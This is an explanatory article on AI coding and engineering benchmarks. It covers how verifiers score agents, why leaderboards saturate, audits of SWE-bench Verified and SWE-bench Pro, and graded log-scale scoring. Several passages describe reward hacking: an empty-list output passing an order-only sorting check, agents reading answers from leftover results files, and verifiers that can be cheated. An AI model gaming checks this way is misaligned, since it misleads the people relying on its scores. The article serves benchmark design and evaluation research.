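# Open-ended, verifiable coding and engineering benchmarks that resist saturation

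## What a coding benchmark measures and when it saturates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing AI models. Coding benchmarks compare how well models write, repair and speed up software, and engineering benchmarks extend the comparison to anything a computer can measure or simulate, from a database to an airframe. AI companies publish the scores when they release a model, customers use them to help choose between models, and researchers use them to track how fast the field is moving. The scores stop being useful for these purposes once the best models score so close together that chance could explain their order. Several of the best-known coding benchmarks have reached that point, and benchmark builders now look for tasks that will distinguish strong models for longer and that a machine can still score.

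### The parts of a benchmark

Early coding benchmarks had a model write one function in a single reply. Most current ones test an agent, which is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a terminal, until it submits a result. The task gives the agent its goal. The task runs in a software environment, which includes files, tools, rules and scoring. A program called a harness gives the model tools, runs its commands and manages its context (the text the model can see at any moment). When the agent submits, code called a verifier checks and scores the submission by running, measuring or simulating it. The benchmark's overall score is usually an average over all the tasks.

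Terminal-Bench is a widely used set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a terminal. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has only four parts: a written instruction, a container (a sealed, reproducible copy of a computer system), a suite of tests, and one worked solution, which shows that the task can be solved.

A score on such a benchmark measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states in its definitions. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, the benchmark described next, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early harness based on text retrieval and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). When two models are tested with different harnesses, the difference in their scores may therefore come from the harnesses rather than the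 models.

Language models also vary from one run to the next, so careful evaluators give an agent several attempts, or trials, at each task. The score then depends on how they combine the trials. In an example from Anthropic, an agent has a 75% chance of success on each trial. Its chance of succeeding in all three of three trials is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding in at least one is above 98%. A leaderboard score is hard to interpret without a label showing which of these it measures.

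### One task from prompt to verdict

SWE-bench (2023) set the pattern for pass/fail coding tasks. It collected resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each issue came with the change a human developer had made to resolve it and the unit tests (small programs that each check one behavior) the developer had added with that change.

One of its tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", because the code reads a variable called kern before giving it a value. The agent receives the report and the SymPy code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It reads files, reproduces the crash and edits the source before submitting a changed version of the code.

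The verifier then runs two groups of tests on the changed code. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's repaired version. Here, one of them checks that kernS now returns 2*x/(x-1) for the reported input. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the developer's repair, and they catch an agent's fix that breaks something else. The agent passes only if every test in both groups passes, with no extra credit for an elegant repair and no partial credit for a near miss.

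This is fair for kernS, since the hidden test checks exactly the behavior that the user complained about. OpenAI contrasts it with a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that the library ignores a setting called copy and asked whether this was intended. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a deprecation warning with one exact wording, which the project's developers had settled in a discussion that the agent never sees, so an agent could make the setting work and still fail. When OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. That figure errs on the high side, because a serious flag from any one of three reviewers was enough. The screening led to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that passed.

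### One correct answer, and an answer a machine can check

A task can be checkable by machine without having only one correct answer, and the scikit-learn case conflates the two. The task had many good answers, but the verifier accepted only one. This kind of verifier is an answer key, a check derived from one expected solution or end state that usually returns pass or fail.

A machine can check an answer without an answer key. For example, if the task is to write a program that sorts a list, there are dozens of algorithms to choose from, and no verifier could store every correct program. The verifier can instead run the submitted program on some lists and confirm that each output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If it checked only the order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. This is reward hacking, which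 means raising the score without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. The benchmark's builder can therefore set a task without knowing the answer, but must state every condition that an acceptable answer has to meet.

A sorting task is still graded as right or wrong. In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a simulator flies each aircraft design that an agent submits and measures how well it performs. A task like this is open-ended because it has no single correct answer, and verifiable because the result can be measured against a stated goal.

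Most programming contest problems have a single optimal solution and pass/fail scoring. *FrontierCS* (2025) instead assembles 107 algorithmic problems for which an expert reviewer confirms that no optimal solution is known, that the scoring is objective and reflects progress, and that a human reference solution is well ahead of the best model. A pass/fail check still applies, since programs that exceed the time or memory limits score zero, but the rest earn more for better solutions.

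Verifiable benchmarks leave out a lot of useful work. For example, whether a survey of a research field is comprehensive depends on its purpose, and experts may disagree about it. A human or another language model has to score the survey, and neither gives the repeatable result that a clock or a simulator does.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the differences between the top models are smaller than the benchmark's measurement error. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines saturation as the loss of reliable separation among the best models, but also requires their scores to be near the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models are tied but not near the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation. In practice, it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so its measurements mostly detect ties, which are what matter to someone choosing between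 models.

A leaderboard can stop ranking models long before any of them passes every solvable task, which is the point Anthropic calls saturation. In April 2026 each of the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) tested all 45 pairs among the top ten on the leaderboard of September 1 and found no statistically significant difference between any two. The paper calls such a group a tier, meaning a set of models whose scores on the benchmark don't differ significantly. Together the ten solved 91% of the tasks, so each agent failed many tasks that another agent in the group could solve.

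A benchmark can still distinguish between models that score close to 100%. If two models score 97% and 99% on 10,000 tasks, the gap between them is about five times the margin of error. Reaching human level doesn't show that a benchmark is saturated either, since two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

Four causes produce saturation, often in combination:

- The tasks are too easy, so every leading model solves nearly all of them.
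- Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data, lets models recall answers instead of working them out, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the post in which the company gave up on that benchmark, documents for several leading models.
- Faulty tests reject good work or accept bad work, as in a SWE-bench Verified task whose tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions.
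- Too few tasks or trials leave a measurement error wider than the real gaps between models.

The number of tasks limits how small a difference between agents a benchmark can detect. If an agent's true success rate is p and it attempts n independent tasks once each, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 78% on 500 tasks, that is about 1.9 percentage points. The difference between two such agents has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, so a gap must reach roughly 5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The largest gap between neighbors in the top ten that Dong and colleagues examined was 1.4 points. Detecting a gap that small would take about 6,700 tasks by this formula, which treats the two agents' results as independent. Comparing the agents task by task on the same tasks can reduce that number, but 500 tasks are still far too few.

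The right fix for saturation depends on its cause. Harder tasks help when the old ones were too easy, but they don't fix tests that reject correct code. Keeping the tasks secret guards against contamination, but a small benchmark remains just as noisy. Having models write out their answers doesn't prevent saturation by itself. Akhtar and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks that have models pick from fixed options with 31 that have them write out an answer, and found no meaningful difference in saturation. They call the written kind open-ended, but a written answer can still have only one correct value, whereas the result of an open-ended engineering task can keep improving.

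### Absolute and relative scores

There are two ways to score such a result. An absolute score measures a quantity, such as a program's runtime, a building's cost or a forecast's error. It does not depend on who else took part, although it may depend on the machine that ran the code. Some pass/fail benchmarks already compute an absolute score. In Terminal-Bench's query-optimize task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The verifier times the new query and compares the time with a threshold but, as Dong and colleagues point out, then discards the time.

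A relative score comes from wins and losses. Its usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each competitor a single strength and makes the probability of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths. Benchmarks often report the strengths on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then

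P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

With equal ratings, the exponent is zero and each side wins half the time. If A is 100 points ahead, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one.

Evaluators use the formula to find the ratings that make the observed results most probable. With two players, if A wins 64 games out of 100, the best estimate of the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points. With more players, a computer searches for the ratings that maximize the sum, over all games, of the logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the actual winner.

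That search never has a unique answer, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding a constant c to every rating leaves every prediction the same, since (b + c) − (a + c) = b − a. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) describes the origin of the scale as arbitrary for this reason. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competing programs, fixes the constant by setting the average rating to an arbitrary value, 1200.

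An Elo rating of 1400 indicates code quality only relative to the other ratings in the pool. If every model improved but its chances of beating the others stayed the same, the ratings would not change. The scale has no top, so a stronger newcomer can always earn a higher rating by beating the current leader. Elo also assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, Elo rates all three equally and wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair.

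### What "multi-agent" covers

Relative scores need opponents, and people call benchmarks that have them multi-agent, a term that covers quite different arrangements. In *CodeClash*, each model writes and revises a program, such as one that steers a tank or plays poker. A platform called an arena runs the programs against one another and decides a winner. Because the programs compete instead of the models, the result bears on programming skill.

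Models can also play directly. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), they bargain, form alliances and persuade each other in a winner-take-all game. The paper ranks 49 models from 999 games, using a relative of the Bradley–Terry model that handles more than two players. The game tests judgment and persuasion, and a model can win without writing a working program.

Models can also set tasks for each other. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a model adds a feature to an open-source project and then hides a bug in it for an opponent to find. Automatic checks confirm that the bug exists, and although a rival model wrote the task, a machine can still check the repair by running the code. "Multi-agent" also commonly means a team of agents that divide up one job. Unlike the arrangements above, that is a way of building a harness, and such a team can take part in any benchmark.

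Benchmark builders have responded to saturation in five ways. The most familiar is to retire the benchmark and replace its tasks with harder ones. A second, which takes less work, is to keep the tasks but score them more finely, so that a program twice as fast as required scores higher than one that barely passes. A third is to set engineering tasks that have no pass mark and measure how good the result is. A fourth is to have models write programs that compete in games, where the opponents get stronger as the models improve. A fifth is to have models set tasks for each other, so that the supply of new tasks no longer depends on human authors.

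## The case for retiring saturated benchmarks and building harder ones

A benchmark on which the leading models are effectively tied still costs money to run, and its results are still used to rank them. A customer who picks the first-ranked model over the fourth may be relying on chance, and a lab that works for weeks to gain another point may only be fitting its model to the quirks of particular tests. Coding scores also feed into safety decisions. OpenAI tracks them under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling severe risks from its models.

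Harder tasks separate models whose scores had bunched together and leave later models room to improve. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) oppose the common practice of replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones, which they call "retire-and-replace". Their examples include MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge replaced by MMLU-Pro, and HumanEval, a set of short Python problems replaced by HumanEval+. To make the practice more orderly, Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to set the criteria for retiring or revising a benchmark while designing it.

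### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified on February 23, 2026, eighteen months after publishing it. Over the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had a flaw that made them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required code details the issue didn't specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the issue didn't describe.

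A SymPy task shows how the second flaw arises. The developer's original change fixed three problems in nthroot_mod, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The task description mentions only one of them, a case in which the function misses the root zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, no agent could score above 84%, and the leaders were already at 81%. Yet the ten best agents on the September leaderboard together solved 91% of the tasks, so together they must have solved at least 35 of the flawed ones. An agent can pass such a task by guessing the unstated requirement, or because its training data included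 the answer.

OpenAI found signs of the latter. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named edit_only, which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning names the parameter and includes the guess that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are Django version numbers.

The company had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over 15 turns, to see what they could reproduce from memory. Gemini 3 Flash produced the developer's fix, including the line numbers, from only a task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a snippet of the task description. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions, a judge model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

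This is good evidence that all three models saw some of the tasks in training, but it is less clear how much that raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models do better on tasks they have seen but gives no figure, so its conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it is plausible but unmeasured. OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. In the same memory test, models reproduced less of SWE-bench Pro, and none could reproduce a complete fix.

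### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro comes from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* reports in its abstract that the benchmark has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories (project code bases), and that part of the set is private. Most evaluators use the 731 public tasks, which cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the change would give a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

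*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published within a day of OpenAI's recommendation, audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found that many of the tests barely checked the feature in question. In one task, users of a forum program should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the tests pass only if an operator meaning "is not one of" wrongly returns false for a value that is absent from the list. The project's developers had made that mistake and later corrected it, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the correction.

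OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its own audit. On July 8, the company retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), published the next day. The best score on the public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that picked out 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher flagged 200 of them as broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, but the true share may be higher because neither review covered the tasks that the filter let through.

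Some of the broken tasks reject correct work and others accept incomplete work. This helps explain how a model could score 80.3% even if 30% of the tasks are broken. To reach that score, it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one.

Harder tasks did not help with this problem because, like the old ones, they came from changes developers had made to real projects. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to confirm one particular change and have no reason to make those tests accept every other good solution. The company now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for benchmarks.

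DeepSWE is one such benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 113 original tasks in 91 repositories and five languages, with hand-written verifiers that check what the program does rather than how the code is written. Datacurve, which made DeepSWE, reports that its reference solutions average 668 lines, against 120 for SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve also audited SWE-bench Pro's verifiers and found 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. The company has an interest in these results because it makes its own benchmark and also builds training data for coding models, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), but its audit is broadly consistent with OpenAI's.

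DeepSWE did not last long either, at least in one prominent ranking. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores coding agents with an index that combines three benchmarks, and its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists each revision. The company launched the index in May 2026 with a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro, which it replaced with DeepSWE a month later. In October it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin.

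| 2026 | Tasks that change a code base | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| May | SWE-bench Pro (hard subset) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| June | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| August | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| September | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| October | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| November | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 |

The third component, a set of questions about code bases, kept its 124 tasks, but Artificial Analysis revised its grading method four times. The company gives no reasons for replacing SWE-bench Pro or DeepSWE, so the replacements don't prove that either had saturated. Some of the other changes were repairs. For example, Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same tasks as 4.0, but its verifiers are harder to cheat.

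The move to FrontierCode also changed what the index measures. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* argues that earlier benchmarks test whether code works but not its quality. FrontierCode therefore tests whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero, and one that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%. A language model does part of the grading, so the harder benchmark's scores are less repeatable than those from a verifier that only runs code.

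### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues looked at 60 widely used benchmarks for language models, most of them outside coding. They compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap. If the two models score s₁ and s₅ on n questions, then

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index S equals 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie exactly, and falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows. The paper treats a benchmark as saturated when S is at least 0.7.

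On MATH-500, for example, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the top score was 99.2% and the fifth-highest was 98.2%. The two products in the first line add up to 0.0256. Dividing by √500, which is 22.4, and taking the square root gives an SE of 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. The one-point gap is 0.30 SEs, so S = exp(−0.087) = 0.92, which is very high.

The usual formula for a standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. With the usual formula, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, which the paper classes as low saturation, although the one-point gap would still not be statistically significant. Only 18% of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same one of the paper's five classes when the formula changes. Their order changes much less (the rank correlation is 0.92), so the index is better for comparing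 benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

By the paper's count, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated. They include LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at 0.77, and LiveBench at 0.99, even though LiveBench regularly gets new questions and the best model scored only 79% on it. The count may already be too low. The paper's examples use scores of models from 2025 and put Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, at a low 0.22. Artificial Analysis replaced that test in its general index in October 2026 with HLE-Diamond, a smaller set of 1,000 questions, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

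The study also asked what goes along with saturation:

- Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated. The share is 43% among those up to two years old and 55% among those older than five years. That trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent factors in a regression that considered all the properties together.
- Larger test sets are less saturated, and this was the other consistent factor. Part of the effect follows from the formula, in which a larger n lowers S even if the scores stay the same.
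- Benchmarks written or selected by experts are less saturated than others of similar age. Their differences in age make it hard to be sure of the cause.
- Hidden test sets made no measurable difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, too few to show that secrecy is useless.

The first of these results is discouraging for anyone planning a replacement, because more than two in five of the newest benchmarks were already saturated. The third result gives some support to OpenAI's call for tasks written by developers.

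### Why the order of the leaders is noise

The strongest argument for retirement comes from Dong and colleagues' findings at the top of three leaderboards. They sort agents into tiers by working down the ranking from the best agent, starting a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. They set the significance threshold so that the chance of any false split is 5%.

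In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were spread over 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten were within 3.6 points of each other and formed one tier. The top ten also formed one tier on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and two on OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents on desktop software. The number of tiers is uncertain, since the single SWE-bench tier split in two in 59% of trials that resampled the tasks. But on all three leaderboards, no agent differed significantly from the one directly below it. The same statistical test separated all ten entries in a set of real entries about 5.7 points apart, so it can detect real differences.

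The verifier is a source of error, as is the limited number of tasks. A separate project, SWE-ABS, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, and these rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing solutions. Stronger tests can change the ranking because agents lose different shares of their passes. The shares ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%, and they still typically differed by about 2 percentage points after allowing for chance.

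Suppose one agent passes 390 of the 500 tasks and the next passes 388, a typical gap between neighbors. If the original tests wrongly accept 18% of the first agent's passing solutions and 16% of the second's, which is an ordinary difference, then the first agent solved about 320 tasks and the second about 326, so their ranking reverses.

Dong and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice. Among the 30 best agents, 18 neighboring pairs had different scores and a corrected result to compare. The stronger tests reversed 8 of those pairs, and deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about 8. Although the stronger tests carry real information, they disturbed the order no more than random deletion did, which is what one would expect if the original order had meant nothing.

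The stronger tests did separate the agents into broad groups, reducing the top tier from 23 of the 30 agents to five. This assumes that the SWE-ABS tests are correct, and Dong and colleagues have no independent check on that. If they are, a better verifier can restore some of a saturated benchmark's ability to separate agents without adding new tasks. The stronger tests still did not produce a full ranking, because the 18 agents that dropped out of the top tier were nearly tied with one another.

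### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

Nadgir and colleagues object that retiring saturated benchmarks discards useful information. Their case study is CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper and must get the code running and answer questions about the results.

Once agents were scoring near the ceiling, the researchers went through logs of their work, partly with the help of language models. They found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, and shortcuts in 20, such as a results file from which an agent could read the answer. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to run into either. The researchers repaired or removed these tasks, added ten new ones and ended up with 39. The best agent solved all of them, so accuracy still could not separate the leaders. Other measurements could:

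- Two agents that each solved 97.4% of the tasks differed in cost by about 60%.
- GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex harness and 51.3% with a harness called CORE-Agent.
- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two harnesses, but the results disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks.
- Five agents that took the test five more times passed 93% of the time on average, while the average confidence they reported was 32%. None of them could tell its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance.

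The researchers also ran a small experiment in which five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. The sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 sessions hit the three-hour limit. The papers were not CORE-Bench tasks, though, so the result supports running this kind of study more than it supports keeping an old benchmark. The participants also co-wrote the paper reporting the experiment, and nobody verified that their results were correct.

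The objection is a good reason to keep old tasks, because people choosing between tied agents can still use them to compare cost and consistency. It is a weaker reason to keep the same headline score. With 39 tasks, a result of 97.4% has a 95% confidence interval from 86.8% to 99.5%, so further analysis of the accuracy figures can't rank the leaders or show whether the next model is better.

If it takes strong agents to expose a benchmark's errors, as the log analysis suggests, a harder replacement starts out with its errors hidden because few agents get far enough to reveal them. SWE-bench Pro partly fits this pattern, since OpenAI published its audit only after scores had reached 80%. However, the LessWrong post shows that errors can be detected early, and OpenAI says that models have made such flaws much easier to find.

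### The broken record of progress

Each replacement also interrupts the record of progress, because scores on the old and new benchmarks can't be compared unless somebody runs the same models on both. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI abandoned it, and the record for SWE-bench Pro starts at 23.3%.

In practice, a lab's results on agent benchmarks are often not comparable from one flagship model to the next. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 model cards, the documents in which companies report a new model's performance, for the flagship models of seven labs from 2024 to 2026. They counted a result as comparable if the lab had used the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and harness for its previous flagship. Only a third of the results on agent benchmarks met that standard. The last flagship card with a score for SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026. The researchers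 acknowledge that saturation is only one reason for this turnover and that contamination is another. Statistical methods can link an old version of a benchmark to a new one, but they require someone to keep running the old tasks or the old models, which usually stops when a benchmark is retired.

### Where harder tasks still have room

How long a replacement benchmark lasts depends on what makes it harder. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the traditional benchmark recipe as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can complete within several hours. It calls this recipe obsolete and proposes dropping at least one of these features.

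One way to make a benchmark harder is to add images. At a staff retreat, Epoch's researchers laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models got around 40% right. A second way is to make the tasks much longer, for example by asking for a C compiler as good and as fast as the ones programmers normally use. A third is to use tasks that are hard to grade and rely on existing human judges, such as the reviewers of a scientific conference. A fourth is to set tasks beyond what human experts can do.

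Only the third of these gives up automated scoring. Longer tasks are the most natural continuation of SWE-bench, and DeepSWE was a step in that direction. They may saturate too, because scores on SWE-bench Pro, which its builders also presented as a test of long tasks, rose by 57 points in eight months. Epoch AI also notes that precisely specified software projects suit models unusually well, because a model can keep testing and improving its work.

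Aiming beyond human experts delays saturation longer when the task is to make something as good as possible. Epoch's examples include AlgoTune, which measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench, which measures how well it can train another model. Such benchmarks may include a human result for comparison, but a model that matches it can go on to score higher.

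## The case for keeping the tasks and changing the score

A pass/fail verifier gives the same score to every program that meets its threshold, no matter how far the program exceeds it. Dong and colleagues argue that much of the saturation on agent benchmarks comes from this scoring rule. They think benchmark builders could often rank agents again by scoring the existing tasks more finely, without writing harder ones.

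### The cap at the reference

Most agent benchmarks grade a run against work a person has already done, such as a developer's fix or an expert's speedup. That work is the benchmark's reference, a strong known solution that sets one point on the score's scale. Once agents regularly match the reference, a pass/fail score has no headroom (room on the scale above the best current score), even if the program could still get much better. Small task sets and faulty tests also make rankings less reliable, but fixing them doesn't add headroom. Even with a flawless verifier, a run whose code is ten times faster than the expert's would get the same score as a run that only matches it.

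Dong and colleagues attribute the cap to answer keys that specify an answer instead of a preference. Someone has to write an answer for each task, and that answer stops being informative once agents match it. A preference such as "faster is better" applies to every speedup task and can still be used for scoring after an agent outperforms the expert.

*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) reaches a similar view from other data. When only success counts, two systems tie on about 75% of the tasks in the benchmarks Diaz examined. Counting partial progress lowers that to about 50%, and also comparing how soon each system made its progress lowers it to about 35%. The rankings also became more stable, which is the more useful finding because any arbitrary rule can break ties. But Diaz's measure rewards agents for working quickly, whereas Dong and colleagues want to reward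 better results.

### Benchmarks that measure a quantity

To test their argument, Dong and colleagues needed released runs on tasks that measure a quantity. Four of their sources are benchmarks from 2024 and 2025.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) contains 40 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, in which about a thousand people compete to write the best program for a problem that nobody can solve exactly. In one contest, the program chooses delivery requests on a grid and plans a route that visits each pickup before its drop-off, and shorter routes score higher. The benchmark converts a program's rank among the human contestants into a performance figure, usually between 0 and 3,500, so that results can be compared across problems.

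*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 498 tasks built from nine Python libraries. For each task, the agent receives a library and a slow workload, and must speed up the workload without breaking the library's tests. Its score is its speedup divided by the expert's, so an agent that achieves a 1.2-fold speedup where the expert achieved 5-fold gets 0.24. Ma and colleagues rejected a "percent solved" score because it tends to be near 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to compare systems.

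AlgoTune, also from 2025, asks for faster versions of 154 numerical programs and measures each speedup against a reference solver.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to train the most accurate predictive models. Each competition has its own accuracy measure, and these are hard to average, so the headline score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, that means finishing in the top 10%. The best agent won medals in 16.9% of attempts in 2024, and *The FM Agent* (2025) reported 43.56%.

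### Turning a quantity into a score

Raw quantities are poorly suited to averaging across tasks. The scores on one ALE-Bench problem span four orders of magnitude. When Dong and colleagues rescaled results linearly, with a bottom-quartile human contestant at 0 and the median one at 1, 5% of the tasks contributed 79% of the total. They use a few requirements to derive a score that is better suited to averaging.

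Let J be the measured quantity, such as runtime. The baseline J_base is usually the result of the agent's starting code, and J_ref is the reference result.

The score should not depend on units. Switching from seconds to milliseconds multiplies both J and J_base by 1,000 but leaves their ratio unchanged. The score must therefore be a function f of the ratio x = J/J_base.

Credit should also add up when improvements build on each other. If one change improves the result by a factor x and another improves it by a further factor y, then making both changes should earn the sum of the two credits:

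f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

If a doubling earns c points, a fourfold gain must earn 2c and an eightfold gain 3c. A gain of √2 must earn c/2, because applying it twice gives a doubling. The only continuous functions that behave this way for every gain are logarithms, f(x) = k log x.

The constant k sets the size of a point. Dividing by log(J_ref/J_base), the reference gap, gives the reference a score of exactly 1 on every task, which makes tasks comparable. Finally, a floor at 0 prevents results worse than the baseline from earning negative credit, and a clip at 3 limits the effect of extreme results:

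s = min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

Suppose the quantity is speedup, with a baseline of 1 and a reference of 4. An agent that doubles the speed scores log 2/log 4 = 0.5, and a speedup of 8 scores 1.5. A speedup of 100 would score 3.3, but scores are capped at 3, which corresponds to a speedup of 4³ = 64. A pass/fail test at the reference would score speedups of 2, 8 and 100 as 0, 1 and 1. The formula also works for runtimes, where lower is better. If the baseline takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 25, a program that takes 50 seconds scores 0.5, because both logarithms are negative and the signs cancel.

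Clipping each task's score at 3 keeps tasks with a weak reference from dominating the average. On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert's speedup was only 1.001. Without a clip, an agent with a speedup of 1.1 would score about 95 there, and Dong and colleagues calculate that this one task would account for a third of the benchmark's total score. With the clip, a task can add at most 3/n to the average over n tasks. The limit of 3 is a convention, and it affects only 4% of ALE-Bench runs. If many runs reach the limit, the reference is too weak and the builder should replace it.

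The requirement that credit adds up is a value judgment. Cutting a runtime from 100 seconds to 50 saves twice as many seconds as cutting it from 50 to 25, but the logarithm gives both cuts the same credit. The logarithm suits cases where proportional gains matter, but someone who pays for computing by the second might prefer to count the seconds saved.

For some quantities, the logarithm has a more specific justification. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has agents improve the algorithms that train or compress AI models. One of its measures is perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average prediction error. Lowering perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 seems to cover 71% of the distance to the perfect value of 1, but the error itself, which is the logarithm of perplexity, falls only from 3.98 to 2.79, or 30% of the way to zero.

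Chi and colleagues score the original algorithm at 0.1 and the theoretical optimum at 1. The best system averages 0.250, which leaves plenty of headroom, but some of it may be out of reach. For example, a perplexity of 1 means predicting every word with certainty, which no model can do on ordinary text. Dong and colleagues use a strong known result instead of a theoretical optimum, and their scale continues above it. For quantities with no natural zero, such as many Kaggle measures, they replace the logarithm with a linear scale but keep the floor and the clip.

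### The same runs under different scores

Dong and colleagues scored the same runs in three ways: pass/fail, partial credit up to the reference, and the graded score, which also gives credit for results above the reference. The reference on ALE-Bench is the median human contestant.

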